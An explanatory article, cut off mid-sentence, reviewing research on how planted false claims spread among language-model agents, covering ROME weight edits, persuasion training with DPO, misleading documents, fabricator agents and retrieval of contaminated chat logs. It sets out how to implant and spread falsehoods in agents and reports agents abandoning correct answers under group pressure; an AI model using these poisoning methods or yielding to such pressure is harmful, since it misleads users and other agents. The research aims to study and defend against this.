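# How false claims spread between language-model agents, and what persuasion has to do with it

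## Agents, shared messages and manipulated knowledge

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces a plausible continuation of it. Since about 2023, developers have also connected models into groups that exchange messages while working on a task. When one model in a group makes a false statement, the others sometimes adopt it as their answer. Most experiments on this problem date from 2024 or later. Some researchers treat it as a computer security problem, in which an attacker plants a falsehood in one model. Others study group reasoning and ask whether discussion corrects errors or spreads them. Researchers disagree about how much persuasion contributes to the spread.

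### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps instead of answering once. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their surroundings. The model reads its input, picks an action, such as searching the web or running code, then reads the result and picks again. Developers often add memory, which consists of notes kept from one step or session to the next, and retrieval, which looks up stored text such as old chats or web pages and adds it to the model's input. They also write a system prompt, standing instructions that set the agent's role and rules.

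The model receives all of this as text. Its only other source of information is what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose messages become part of one another's input. The simplest version is a group chat. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software kit for building such systems, a coordinator picks the next speaker and then sends the reply to every other agent, so each has the whole conversation as input for its next turn. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, connects agents more loosely. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teammates that each keep their own context, write to one another's mailboxes (files on the user's disk) and share a task list.

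Researchers have paid most attention to debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate and found that the field had settled on one narrow design, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages word for word, memory is short-term, and a vote decides the final answer. They attribute this to convention, since few studies had systematically compared the alternatives. Most findings about debate therefore come from this one design.

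How a debate ends can matter too. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ended three-agent debates by either voting or "consensus". Under voting, the agents state their final answers after the third turn and vote anonymously, and if they tie, they debate for up to two more turns. Under "consensus", the group's answer is whatever the last speaker holds in the final turn, even if the other agents disagree.

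### How output becomes input

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, write one step of one agent as a formula:

$$(s_i(t),\, m_i(t)) = \pi_{\theta_i}\big(q,\; V_i(t-1),\; W_i(t),\; M_i(t-1)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is agent $i$'s language model, with weights $\theta_i$. It receives the claim under discussion, $q$; the positions and messages of its neighbours from the previous round, $V_i(t-1)$; the results of a web search, $W_i(t)$; and its own private memory, $M_i(t-1)$. It produces a stance $s_i(t)$, which is accept, reject or uncertain, and a message $m_i(t)$. Each neighbour receives that message as part of its own $V$ in the next round. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) sets up its debates in much the same way, but adds the agent's role and current conversation partner to the inputs.

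In the network that Yu and colleagues built, agents also publish articles that others can find by searching. If a neighbour sends a false claim as a message and publishes it as an article, the claim can appear in both $V$ and $W$, and after one round in $M$ as well. The agent cannot tell from the arrangement itself that all three copies come from one source.

Agents do use such material as evidence. Becker and colleagues cite a digital forensics test in which language models received an examiner's interpretation of Windows file timestamps. The interpretation rested on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 switches off last-access updates by default. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation even though they had the knowledge to object.

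### A fact with one part changed

To measure whether a false claim has spread, researchers need claims with a checkable answer. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, take over a notation from work on editing what models know. A fact is a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, and a manipulated fact is the same triple with another object in the last place:

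$$e = (s,\, r,\, o \rightarrow o^*)$$

Ju and colleagues' standard example is a fact about the American athlete Kenny Lofton. The subject is Lofton, the relation is "professionally plays the sport", and the true object is baseball. The counterfactual version replaces baseball with football, and the toxic version replaces it with "beggar". In this literature, "counterfactual" means contrary to fact, not what would have happened under other circumstances. A toxic claim is false and also demeaning or harmful. Ju and colleagues took a thousand counterfactual entries from each of two existing collections built on Wikipedia, CounterFact and zsRE, and had the language model GPT-4 write the toxic replacements.

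In this notation, the subject and relation together form a question, so a program can check whether an agent's answer matches $o$ or $o^*$. The notation also assumes that each question has exactly one right answer and that the collection contains it, but some of the examples Ju and colleagues print do not meet this assumption. One marks Canada as the true answer for the country where *Doctor Who* was developed, although the BBC made the series in Britain. One "toxic" entry changes the legally declared language of the Philippines from English to Tagalog. That change is hardly demeaning, and it is close to true, since Filipino, the national language, is a standardised form of Tagalog. A few such entries do not invalidate an experiment with a thousand questions per collection, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences between the counterfactual and toxic results.

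Changing a single word also produces a falsehood with little detail. In *Believe It or Not*, a study of how firmly models hold false facts, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) write several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, because an isolated change leaves its consequences open. For example, stating only that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether the Earth's year would keep its length.

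Manipulated knowledge is a false factual claim that someone has deliberately placed in an agent or in what it reads. The definition applies even if the other agents didn't already know the truth. Without context, the three models that Ju and colleagues used correctly answered 33% to 51% of the CounterFact questions and 13% to 24% of the zsRE questions, so for many entries the false claim may have replaced little or no correct knowledge.

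### What the definition leaves out

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, which produces false claims that nobody planted. Hallucinated and planted claims differ only in their origin, which an agent that receives one usually cannot see. The two can also occur together, as when an agent with a planted belief about Lofton hallucinates match reports that support it.

Outdated information was once true. The Lofton entry is worded in the present tense, but Lofton last played in the major leagues in 2007, so "baseball" is strictly speaking an outdated answer. Adding a date to the relation ("played professionally in the 1990s") fixes this. A once-true fact becomes manipulated knowledge only if somebody presents it as current while knowing that it is not.

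Fiction and opinion are harder to exclude, because the experiments include them. Becker and colleagues test agents on three sets of questions. Complex Web Questions contains factual questions. In WinoGrande, agents choose which of two words fits a gap in a short invented scene, so a misleading passage can support the wrong word without contradicting anything in the real world. The third set requires moral judgments, so "accuracy" means agreement with the verdict recorded in the data. Only the first set strictly measures the spread of false factual claims. Becker and colleagues also had some passages written as satire, which is a different kind of borderline case. A reader who recognises satire need not come away with a false belief, but an agent that summarises it in one plain sentence for other agents turns it into an ordinary falsehood.

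Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on how unpleasant it is. A true statement that demeans someone is not a toxic claim in the sense used here. One example from Ju and colleagues concerns the German general Hans Jeschonnek, whose recorded cause of death is suicide; the false version says he died in a hunting accident. A filter that removed harsh content could delete the true, grimmer statement and keep the false one.

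An invented product does not fit the notation well, because there is no true object to replace. Yu and colleagues build all of their 540 claims this way. Each asserts that some named thing belongs to a category when nothing fits the description, as with the non-existent smart wristband that several AI assistants recommended in 2026. Such a claim still counts as manipulated knowledge, because it is false and somebody placed it deliberately. An agent can check "Lofton played football" against what it learned in training or against any sports page, but for a made-up product it finds no page that contradicts the claim and has to treat that absence as a reason for doubt. Claims about events after a model's training data ends pose a similar problem. An example is one of the false facts in the study by Slocum and colleagues, that Indonesia withdrew its application to the BRICS group of states in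 January 2025.

### Claims and instructions

A claim such as "Kenny Lofton played football" can be true or false, whereas an agent can only follow or decline an instruction such as "Tell the others that Kenny Lofton played football." Security researchers have written extensively about instructions that attackers hide in web pages or messages in the hope that an agent will obey them. Yu and colleagues treat the passing of such instructions between agents as a related but separate subject.

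Existing safeguards often address who can give an agent instructions or permission. When one Claude Code agent writes to another, the software labels the message as coming from another Claude session, not from the user, and Anthropic does not let a teammate grant permission on the user's behalf. In the tool's automatic mode, a classifier treats a relayed approval as untrusted input. But a teammate might wrongly report that nothing in the program uses a certain function any more. That report gives no order and asks for no permission, and labelling its sender does not show whether it is true.

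A model does not always distinguish information from instructions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt. When an unaltered model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. A model trained to absorb the facts as its own knowledge still sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that", which the researchers read as treating the fact as an instruction. An agent that repeats another agent's false claim may likewise be following what it takes to be the task's instructions.

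### Harmless prompts, and three ways in

This line of research began with the puzzle that a false claim can spread even when every agent has a harmless prompt. Ju and colleagues imagine a platform that writes all the prompts, which the attacker cannot change. Each prompt gives an agent a name, gender, personality, style and some hobbies, and asks it to discuss a given topic. The claim still spread to agents that nobody had altered. Reading the prompts would not identify the source, because all five ask for a chat about an athlete.

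In that experiment, the attacker introduced the falsehood by altering the weights of one agent's model before the agent joined. Two other methods are common. An agent with ordinary weights may read a misleading document. Becker and colleagues, for example, give some of their three debaters a false passage as extra information, without warning them that it might be wrong. Experimenters may also instruct an agent to advocate the claim, as Yu and colleagues do with agents they call fabricators. The other agents in that network have no instruction to favour the claim, so why they would accept it still needs explaining.

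The three methods produce quite different source agents, as a comparison of how often each one gives the false answer at the outset shows.

| Way in | Study | What the experimenters change | False answer from the source agent at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Ju and colleagues | Numbers inside one agent's model | 81% to 99% of CounterFact questions, depending on the model, when the agent is alone |
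| Misleading document | Becker and colleagues | A passage in the input of some agents | 30% to 64% of debates, in the first turn |
| Instruction to advocate | Yu and colleagues | The prompt of one or more agents | Always, by design |

How well a source agent stands up to contradiction probably also depends on how the false claim was planted. Slocum and colleagues put the same false facts into one model by three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct editing of the weights, and further training on thousands of synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. The prompted model used the false fact in its work but often gave it up when a second model argued against it. The edited model did badly on nearly every test, often picking up one aspect of the fact and missing the rest. The model trained on documents mostly held its ground and argued back, except where the fact contradicted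 basic knowledge of the world. Slocum and colleagues tested models singly, and with a different editing technique from the one in the 2024 experiment, so their results cannot predict what happens in a group. But they are a good reason not to assume that a spreading rate measured in one kind of experiment holds in another, because a source agent that gives way at the first objection will expose the others to different conversations than one that argues back.

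The three set-ups differ less for the receiving agent than for the source agent. An altered agent's chat messages may be stored and later retrieved like any other misleading document, and a fabricator's articles reach the other agents as search results. Findings about how an ordinary agent treats a false message should therefore generalize across the three set-ups better than findings about how often the source agent prevails.

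## The 2024 experiment: one altered agent in a group chat

Ju and colleagues began this line of research in July 2024 with an experiment in which one altered agent joins four ordinary agents in a group chat and makes a false claim. As Ju and colleagues note, Gu and colleagues had shown a few months earlier that an attack could spread from agent to agent, with one doctored image in one agent's memory setting off harmful behaviour in nearly every agent of a large group. The new experiment instead put the falsehood into the weights of a single model.

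Ju and colleagues concluded that fabricated evidence easily persuades ordinary agents, and that an agent trained to produce such evidence spreads its claim further. Their figures strongly support the second conclusion for only one of the three models they tested.

### Five agents and fifteen messages

Each group consists of five copies of the same language model, one of them altered. Ju and colleagues prompt all five to discuss the subject of the false claim, such as the sport that Kenny Lofton played. The agents speak in turn for three rounds, starting with the altered one, and each sees every message. The researchers then ask each agent about the subject, with the conversation still in its input, and count the false answers. The adoption rate is the share of the four ordinary agents' answers that are false.

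They also repeated the question in different words, to see whether the false answer depended on the phrasing, and asked about related facts that the edit should leave unchanged. For example, an edit that makes a model say Lionel Messi plays basketball should not change its answers about Cristiano Ronaldo.

The experiment used Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B, small chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. Ju and colleagues used open models because the attacker has to edit the model's weights. All three models are long superseded, and the reported percentages apply only to them. A comparison between two conditions is more likely to hold for newer models, but even the comparisons came out quite differently across these three.

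### Training an agent to argue

The alteration has two stages. The first one involves no false claim at all. The model answers a set of factual questions twice, once with a request for a long paragraph full of evidence and once with a request for a brief reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then shifts the model towards the long ones. In its standard form, DPO adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

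$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the long one) and $y_l$ is the rejected answer (the short one). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the model before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its original state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. The loss falls as the long answer becomes more likely relative to the short one.

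Ju and colleagues print the formula without the leading minus sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, because minimising the formula as printed would train the agent to be brief.

The model wrote both answers itself, so the training only makes it do by default what it could already do on request. After this stage alone, an agent would argue at length for whatever answer it has, including the correct one.

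### Changing one stored fact

The second stage plants the falsehood, and it relies on a hypothesis about where models keep facts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block that, on this hypothesis, works somewhat like a lookup table. The mention of a subject produces a list of numbers that serves as a key, and a matrix $W$ turns the key into a second list of numbers, the value, which carries information about the subject towards the output. To change a fact, one changes what $W$ returns for one key. ROME, the editing method that Ju and colleagues use, does so with an update of this form:

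$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}k^*}$$

In the Lofton example, $k^*$ is the key for "Kenny Lofton" and $v^*$ is a value that leads the model to continue with "football". Multiplying the new matrix $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $a^{\top}k$, so ROME picks a list of numbers $a$ that keeps this product small for other subjects. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row. ROME finds $v^*$ by a search that raises the probability of the false object and penalises changes to other things the model would write about the subject.

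The edit was less precise in practice than in theory. On its own, the altered Vicuna model gave the false answer to 98.6% of the CounterFact questions as originally worded, but to only 52.4% when they were reworded. It also answered 33.1% of the neighbouring questions correctly, compared with 42.1% for an unaltered copy.

A general ability test would not have exposed the alteration. Ju and colleagues ran MMLU, an exam of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after both stages. Vicuna scored 48.50% before and 48.51% after, and LLaMA stayed within 0.02 points of its original 66.59%. Scores should barely change when only a single fact about a baseball player is altered. Gemma's score did not change either, but it was 13.7%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Something evidently went wrong in how Gemma's answers were read, so its steady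 score does not show that its abilities survived.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Ju and colleagues describe the edited agent as accepting the altered fact as true. Later work gives some reason to doubt this. Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. One of their 24 false facts is that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To test whether a model used the fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test whether it kept to the fact, they told the model that its training included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or they had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. They also read the model's internal activity with probes, simple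 classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

Direct editing did badly on these tests, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Slocum and colleagues had to split their long descriptions into single-sentence edits, while ROME changed one short fact in the 2024 experiment. They also used a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, on a model with 70 billion weights. Still, the weakness they found matches the 2024 figures, where the model gave the edited fact in one wording but lost it half the time in another, which shows that the fact was not well integrated.

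Training on thousands of synthetic documents worked much better. Asking such a model to reason for longer hardly reduced its use of the false fact. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. But a model trained on the false fact that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems and correctly marked it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. In the strictest test, on a Llama model with eight billion weights, probes could still pick out all but the most plausible implanted facts, which were a minority. Slocum and colleagues add that a fact can look different inside the model without the model disbelieving it, since training on synthetic text may leave other traces.

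The altered agent therefore probably argued rather weakly for its claim, and the 2024 adoption rates may understate what a more thorough attacker could achieve.

### Bare assertion against fabricated evidence

Before running any group chats, Ju and colleagues tested how single, unaltered models respond to a false claim in the prompt. Some prompts contained only the false answer. Others also contained invented evidence, written either by the same model or by GPT-4, a much stronger model. The table gives the percentage of false answers.

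| Model | Questions | No claim | Bare claim | Claim with the model's own evidence | Claim with GPT-4's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | CounterFact | 1.5 | 47.7 | 87.1 | 95.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | CounterFact | 1.4 | 75.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 7B | CounterFact | 1.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 99.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | zsRE | 5.2 | 71.2 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | zsRE | 5.1 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 92.1 |
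| Gemma 7B | zsRE | 4.3 | 90.5 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

Self-written evidence raised the share of false answers in ten of the twelve combinations of model and collection. The two exceptions were both with LLaMA, whose share fell slightly on zsRE and from 66.0% to 59.2% on the toxic zsRE claims. On CounterFact, evidence raised Vicuna's share from 47.7% to 87.1%. The effect of self-written evidence was usually close to that of GPT-4's, so an attacker would not need a stronger model to write the arguments.

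These results suggest that the models tended to repeat whatever answer was in their prompt, and that evidence raised acceptance further where this tendency was weaker. The bare claim alone raised Gemma's acceptance on CounterFact from 1.0% to 96.0%, and even for Vicuna it accounted for more than half of the total rise. Ju and colleagues conclude instead that a convincing narrative moves models from low to high acceptance, which the test supports less well.

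Ju and colleagues also counted correct answers, and some replies were scored as both false and correct. With a bare claim, 75.7% of LLaMA's CounterFact answers counted as false and 37.8% as correct, so at least 13.5% must have counted as both, presumably because the program looked for the word anywhere in the reply. A reply such as "Lofton played baseball, not football" might then count as acceptance of football. If so, the table overstates how well bare claims worked. LLaMA's correct answers fell from 37.8% with a bare claim to 13.3% with self-written evidence, a bigger change than the rise in false answers. This suggests that evidence mattered somewhat more for LLaMA on CounterFact than the table indicates. It still seems to have mattered very little on zsRE, where LLaMA's correct answers only fell from 13.7% to 11.2%.

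### Adoption in the group

The group experiment compares an agent that has only the edited fact with one that also had the persuasion training. The table gives the percentage of false answers after three rounds, except in the column on the altered agent alone.

| Model | Questions | Ordinary agents, edit only | Ordinary agents, edit and persuasion training | Altered agent alone | Altered agent in the group, both stages |
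|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | CounterFact | 23.1 | 42.3 | 98.6 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | CounterFact | 36.0 | 38.4 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 7B | CounterFact | 47.3 | 50.9 | 93.4 | 61.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | zsRE | 29.8 | 43.3 | 90.1 | 53.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | zsRE | 18.6 | 22.2 | 73.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 7B | zsRE | 37.3 | 40.3 | 66.2 | 50.1 |

There is no reasonable doubt that the false answers spread. Unaltered models without context gave them 1% to 5% of the time. After a chat with one altered agent, ordinary agents gave them 19% to 47% of the time, even though the altered agent had no training in persuasion. Adoption also rose gradually from round to round.

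Persuasion training added 19 points for Vicuna on CounterFact and 13.5 on zsRE. For LLaMA and Gemma, it added between 2.4 and 3.6 points. With a thousand questions per condition, any one of these smaller gains could be due to chance. Since all four comparisons showed a gain, the training likely had a real effect on LLaMA and Gemma, but a much smaller one than on Vicuna. One possible reason is that Vicuna responded most to evidence in the single-agent test. Another is that LLaMA and Gemma already gave detailed, well-supported answers before the training, which may have left less for it to change.

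The experiment cannot separate the persuasive effect of length from that of evidence, because the preferred answers in the training were both longer and richer in evidence than the rejected ones. A longer message takes up more of the conversation that the other agents read, and probably repeats the false answer more often. Separating the two effects would require one agent trained to write long messages without evidence and another trained to give evidence briefly.

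Persuasion training also made the altered agent keep to its own false claim more often. At the end of the CounterFact chats, the altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 54.4% of the time without the training and 62.7% with it. On zsRE, the rate rose from 38.1% to 53.6%. Some of the extra adoption by other agents may therefore have come from the altered agent giving up its claim less often, perhaps because its own long arguments were still in its input when it next spoke. Later experiments test persuasion more cleanly by holding the source fixed and varying only the wording of the claim.

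An altered agent can hardly spread a false claim that it doesn't consistently repeat itself. As a baseline, Ju and colleagues planted the false facts by standard fine-tuning instead of ROME. Only 5% to 20% of the ordinary agents' CounterFact answers were false afterwards, but the altered agents themselves gave the false answer just 12% to 40% of the time in those chats.

Adoption also depended on the wording of the questions. When Ju and colleagues reworded the CounterFact questions, adoption after the full attack fell from 42.3% to 26.7% for Vicuna and from 50.9% to 28.7% for Gemma. On zsRE, it hardly changed for Vicuna. This may be because CounterFact questions are unfinished sentences, while zsRE questions are complete ones. Either way, much of the CounterFact adoption consisted of agents completing a familiar phrase with the word the group had been using.

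The chat also affected answers about neighbouring facts, although Ju and colleagues call this impact limited. The ordinary Gemma agents got 32.1% of the neighbouring CounterFact questions right on their own and 20.0% after the full attack. The ordinary LLaMA agents improved from 37.4% to 54.4%.

### The group's effect on the altered agent

The ordinary agents also influenced the altered agent, though Ju and colleagues present it as the attacker and the others as victims. On its own, the altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer to 98.6% of the CounterFact questions. After three rounds of discussion with four ordinary agents, it did so for 62.7%. On zsRE, its rate fell from 90.1% to 53.6%.

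The CounterFact drop probably overstates the influence of the other agents. Rewording the questions had already cut the altered agent's score to 52.4% when it was alone, and the chat only lowered that to 47.8%. An edit that depends on exact wording may fail simply because a long conversation precedes the question. The zsRE results are better evidence of influence, because the drop also appears with reworded questions, from 70.0% to 51.1% for Vicuna and from 71.7% to 45.1% for LLaMA. LLaMA's altered agent showed no drop on CounterFact.

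The unaltered Vicuna model answered about half of the CounterFact questions correctly, so the ordinary agents would often have brought the true answer into the chat alongside the false one. The discussion seems to have both spread the falsehood to some agents and corrected the agent that introduced it. The adoption rates are averages over discussions in which the balance between these two effects varied.

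### Toxic claims

Claims that were demeaning as well as false spread less. After the full attack, ordinary agents gave the toxic answer to 15% to 18% of the CounterFact questions and to 10% to 11% of the zsRE questions. On CounterFact, persuasion training increased adoption, most of all for Vicuna, where it rose from 6.6% to 15.3%. On zsRE, adoption fell slightly for Vicuna and Gemma and rose slightly for LLaMA.

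Ju and colleagues attribute the lower rates to alignment, the training that makes chat models avoid harmful content. The single-agent test partly supports this. With no source agent and only a bare claim in the prompt, Vicuna gave the toxic answer 27.3% of the time on CounterFact, compared with 47.7% for ordinary false answers. In the group, however, much of the difference arose because the altered agent itself gave the toxic answer less often, only 15% to 37% of the time by the end of the chat. For every 100 false answers from the altered Vicuna agent on CounterFact, each ordinary agent gave about 67 when the claims were merely false and 62 when they were toxic. By this rough measure, the ordinary agents resisted toxic claims only a little more than other false claims.

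Many toxic claims are also absurd, so a model could reject them for reasons unrelated to alignment. One replaces the class of a Second World War frigate with "rubber dinghy". A model could reject "beggar" as the name of a sport simply because it isn't one. A fair test of alignment would compare demeaning and harmless falsehoods that are equally plausible.

The table of toxic results also lists identical figures on all three measures for the altered Vicuna and LLaMA agents alone on zsRE. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

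### Group size and speaking order

Ju and colleagues tested Vicuna on CounterFact in groups of different sizes. The adoption rate was 45.8% with one altered and one ordinary agent, 41.2% in groups of three, 42.3% in groups of five and 28.8% in groups of ten. They conclude that smaller communities are more vulnerable. Each ordinary agent was less likely to adopt the claim in a group of ten than in the smaller groups, but more agents adopted it in total. On average, 2.6 of the nine ordinary agents in a group of ten did so, compared with 0.46 in a group of two, which left more agents that could carry the claim elsewhere.

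Adding agents also reduces the altered agent's share of the messages, from half in a pair to a tenth in a group of ten. The lower rate in larger groups may reflect this smaller share, the larger number of agents who can object, or the longer text that an old model has to handle. Keeping the altered agent's share constant across group sizes would help to separate these explanations.

Speaking order had a large effect, but not the same one in every model. The table shows adoption on CounterFact in per cent.

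| When the altered agent speaks | Vicuna 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in each round | 42.3 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| In random order | 48.7 | 56.6 | 55.6 |
| Last in each round | 31.2 | 49.5 | 21.9 |

Random order gave the highest adoption in all three models. Ju and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it keeps the ordinary agents from becoming steadily sceptical of the altered one. They also write that speaking first works better than speaking last because early messages set the direction of the discussion. The results for Vicuna and Gemma fit this explanation, but in LLaMA adoption was 11 points higher when the altered agent spoke last, even though four ordinary agents had already given their views. For LLaMA and Gemma, speaking order mattered far more than persuasion training did.

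### What the setting made easy

The platform assigned the false claim's subject as the topic of discussion, so the altered agent did not have to bring Lofton's sport into a conversation about something else, and the ordinary agents could not ignore it. Ju and colleagues then asked about the same subject. The experiment therefore measures what happens once a claim is the centre of attention, but gives little evidence of how often a false claim would get that attention without an assigned topic.

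Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up in which agents complete a task together (Ju, Wang and colleagues, *Investigating the Robustness of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Knowledge Conflicts*). Moderate conflicts between what different agents knew could even help, by prompting the group to consider more options, but performance dropped sharply once there were too many conflicts for the group to repair. A team writing a program can often choose a solution that doesn't depend on the false fact, an option that five agents don't have when their only job is to talk about Lofton's sport.

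The agents in the group chat also could not check claims by searching the web or opening a document. They had only their training and the other agents' messages to go on, and for many questions their training did not contain the answer. An agent that knows nothing about Lofton and hears from another that he played football isn't making an obvious mistake when it says "football". It would be more worrying if agents gave up a right answer they had known, but a plain adoption rate does not separate the two cases.

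Ju and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles and simple turn-taking leave out much of what real agents do. They expect tools could make the threat worse. Tools might equally reduce it by letting an agent look up Lofton's career. In a later version of their study, supervisory agents that watched the chat reduced the spread, as did prompts that asked agents to verify claims.

### Retrieval of stored chats

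The chat doesn't change an ordinary agent's weights, so the agent loses the false claim once the conversation leaves its input. But agents often keep records, so Ju and colleagues tested what happens when agents save the conversation and look it up later. They split each chat into fifteen pieces, one for each agent in each round, and put the pieces from a thousand chats into one searchable store. Only one of those chats concerned the fact in question. An ordinary agent then received the question along with the one, three, five or ten pieces that best matched it.

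With ten pieces retrieved from the store, Vicuna gave the false answer to 40.5% of the CounterFact questions, LLaMA to 40.4% and Gemma to 50.7%. These rates are almost the same as those straight after the live chat. On zsRE, the agents gave the false answer to 26% to 32% of the questions, which is lower than the live rate for Vicuna and Gemma and slightly higher for LLaMA. Even a single piece was often enough. LLaMA gave 40.4% false answers on CounterFact with one piece, the same as with ten. Correct answers also became rarer. Vicuna answered 50.5% of the CounterFact questions correctly without context and 28.5% with ten pieces.

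When toxic claims reached the models through retrieval, Vicuna gave the toxic answer on CounterFact at most 5% of the time, while LLaMA and Gemma gave it 17% to 23% of the time. The rates for LLaMA and Gemma were about the same as after the live chat, or somewhat higher.

The similar rates suggest that these models respond to a false claim in much the same way whether they meet it in a conversation or in a saved copy of one. They also mean that the claim persists because the chat is saved. An agent that took part in the chat and then lost access to the record would return to its state before the chat, and a fresh copy of the same model that had never joined the chat should respond to the record just as the participant does. Ju and colleagues call this the second hop of a chain, since the altered agent is no longer present and most of the stored pieces come from ordinary agents.

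The store was unusually favourable to the falsehood, though, because it held a thousand chats, each with an altered agent in it, and no reliable source on the same subject. A search for Lofton's sport could return only the contaminated discussion or something irrelevant. Most real stores would hold competing documents, and the result would then depend on which ones the search ranks highest and how the agent weighs them.

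## Believing a claim, repeating it and going along with the group

An ordinary agent that answered "football" after the 2024 group chat about Kenny Lofton might have treated the claim as true, taken the question to be about what the group concluded, or gone along with the others. Later experiments were designed to separate these explanations, but their results differ on which is most common.

### Four signs of belief

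A false claim can appear in an agent's messages to the group, in its answer when somebody asks it alone, in the probability it assigns to the false answer, and in what it does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define two of these exactly. A stated belief is an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and behaviour is an action $a$ that the agent picks from a set of available tools. A belief shift is a change in either one after a context $c$ has built up in the agent's input:

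$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c), \qquad p(a \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(a \mid x, c)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty context. In the Lofton example, $y$ is the sport the agent names, and $a$ might be its choice of whether to search a baseball or a football archive for a photograph of him.

An agent's answer reveals less than the probability behind it. An agent that gives "football" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% may both answer "football", but a small shift in probability would change the first agent's answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, ask a separate yes-or-no question after each persuasive message and record the probability of the model's first word. They count a model as having changed if it switches its answer, even if its reply rejects the message. But even a high probability doesn't establish that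 the model believes the claim. The model may favor "football" only because it takes the question to be about what was said in the chat.

When experimenters ask an agent "alone", they only hide its answer from the other agents. They always leave some record of the chat in its input, such as the last few rounds or a summary, because an ordinary agent with an empty input would answer as it did before the chat.

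The signs can combine in several ways.

| In the chat | Asked alone for its own view | Archive it searches | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" | "Baseball" | Baseball | Compliance |
| "Football" | "Football", but only in one wording | Baseball | Repeating a phrase from the chat |
| "Football" | "Football", in any wording | Baseball | A stated belief that does not guide action |
| Hedges or changes the subject | "Football", in any wording | Football | A belief that the agent does not voice |
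| "Football" | "Football", in any wording | Football | A belief that the agent also voices |

I would say an agent believes that Lofton is a footballer if it searches the football archive and answers "football" however the question is worded, whether or not it voices the claim. Assuming that it holds this belief is the best way to predict what it will do next. The belief may disappear when the chat ends, but a belief can be brief. An agent that answers "football" but then searches the baseball archive is a borderline case. I would not call it belief when an agent only goes along with the group or repeats a phrase.

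### MANBENCH: answers at once and answers from notes

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a group talks an agent out of a correct answer, and how much of the effect remains when the agent works from notes. Its benchmark, MANBENCH, is named after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. MANBENCH has 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks. For each question, a language model picks the most tempting wrong option, and the group argues for it.

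The agent under test first answers alone, then sees messages from other participants, usually five. A model writes these messages and is instructed to make the wrong option look reasonable. In one group, all participants have the same instructions. In the other, each has a role: one states the wrong answer first, another adds invented details, a third agrees in order to suggest a majority, a fourth speaks as an expert, and the last expresses doubt before agreeing. Both groups argue for the false answer, so comparing them measures only the effect of the roles.

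The agent answers either immediately, with the messages in view, or from memory. In the memory version, it writes down its answer and a summary of its thinking, then gets the question again with only the summary. In one example, the question is how many tails humans have. The agent describes the case for three tails as compelling in its summary, then answers "three". An agent that keeps a wrong answer in this test may just be relying on its own summary.

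The main measure is the reality shift rate, the share of initially correct answers that the agent loses:

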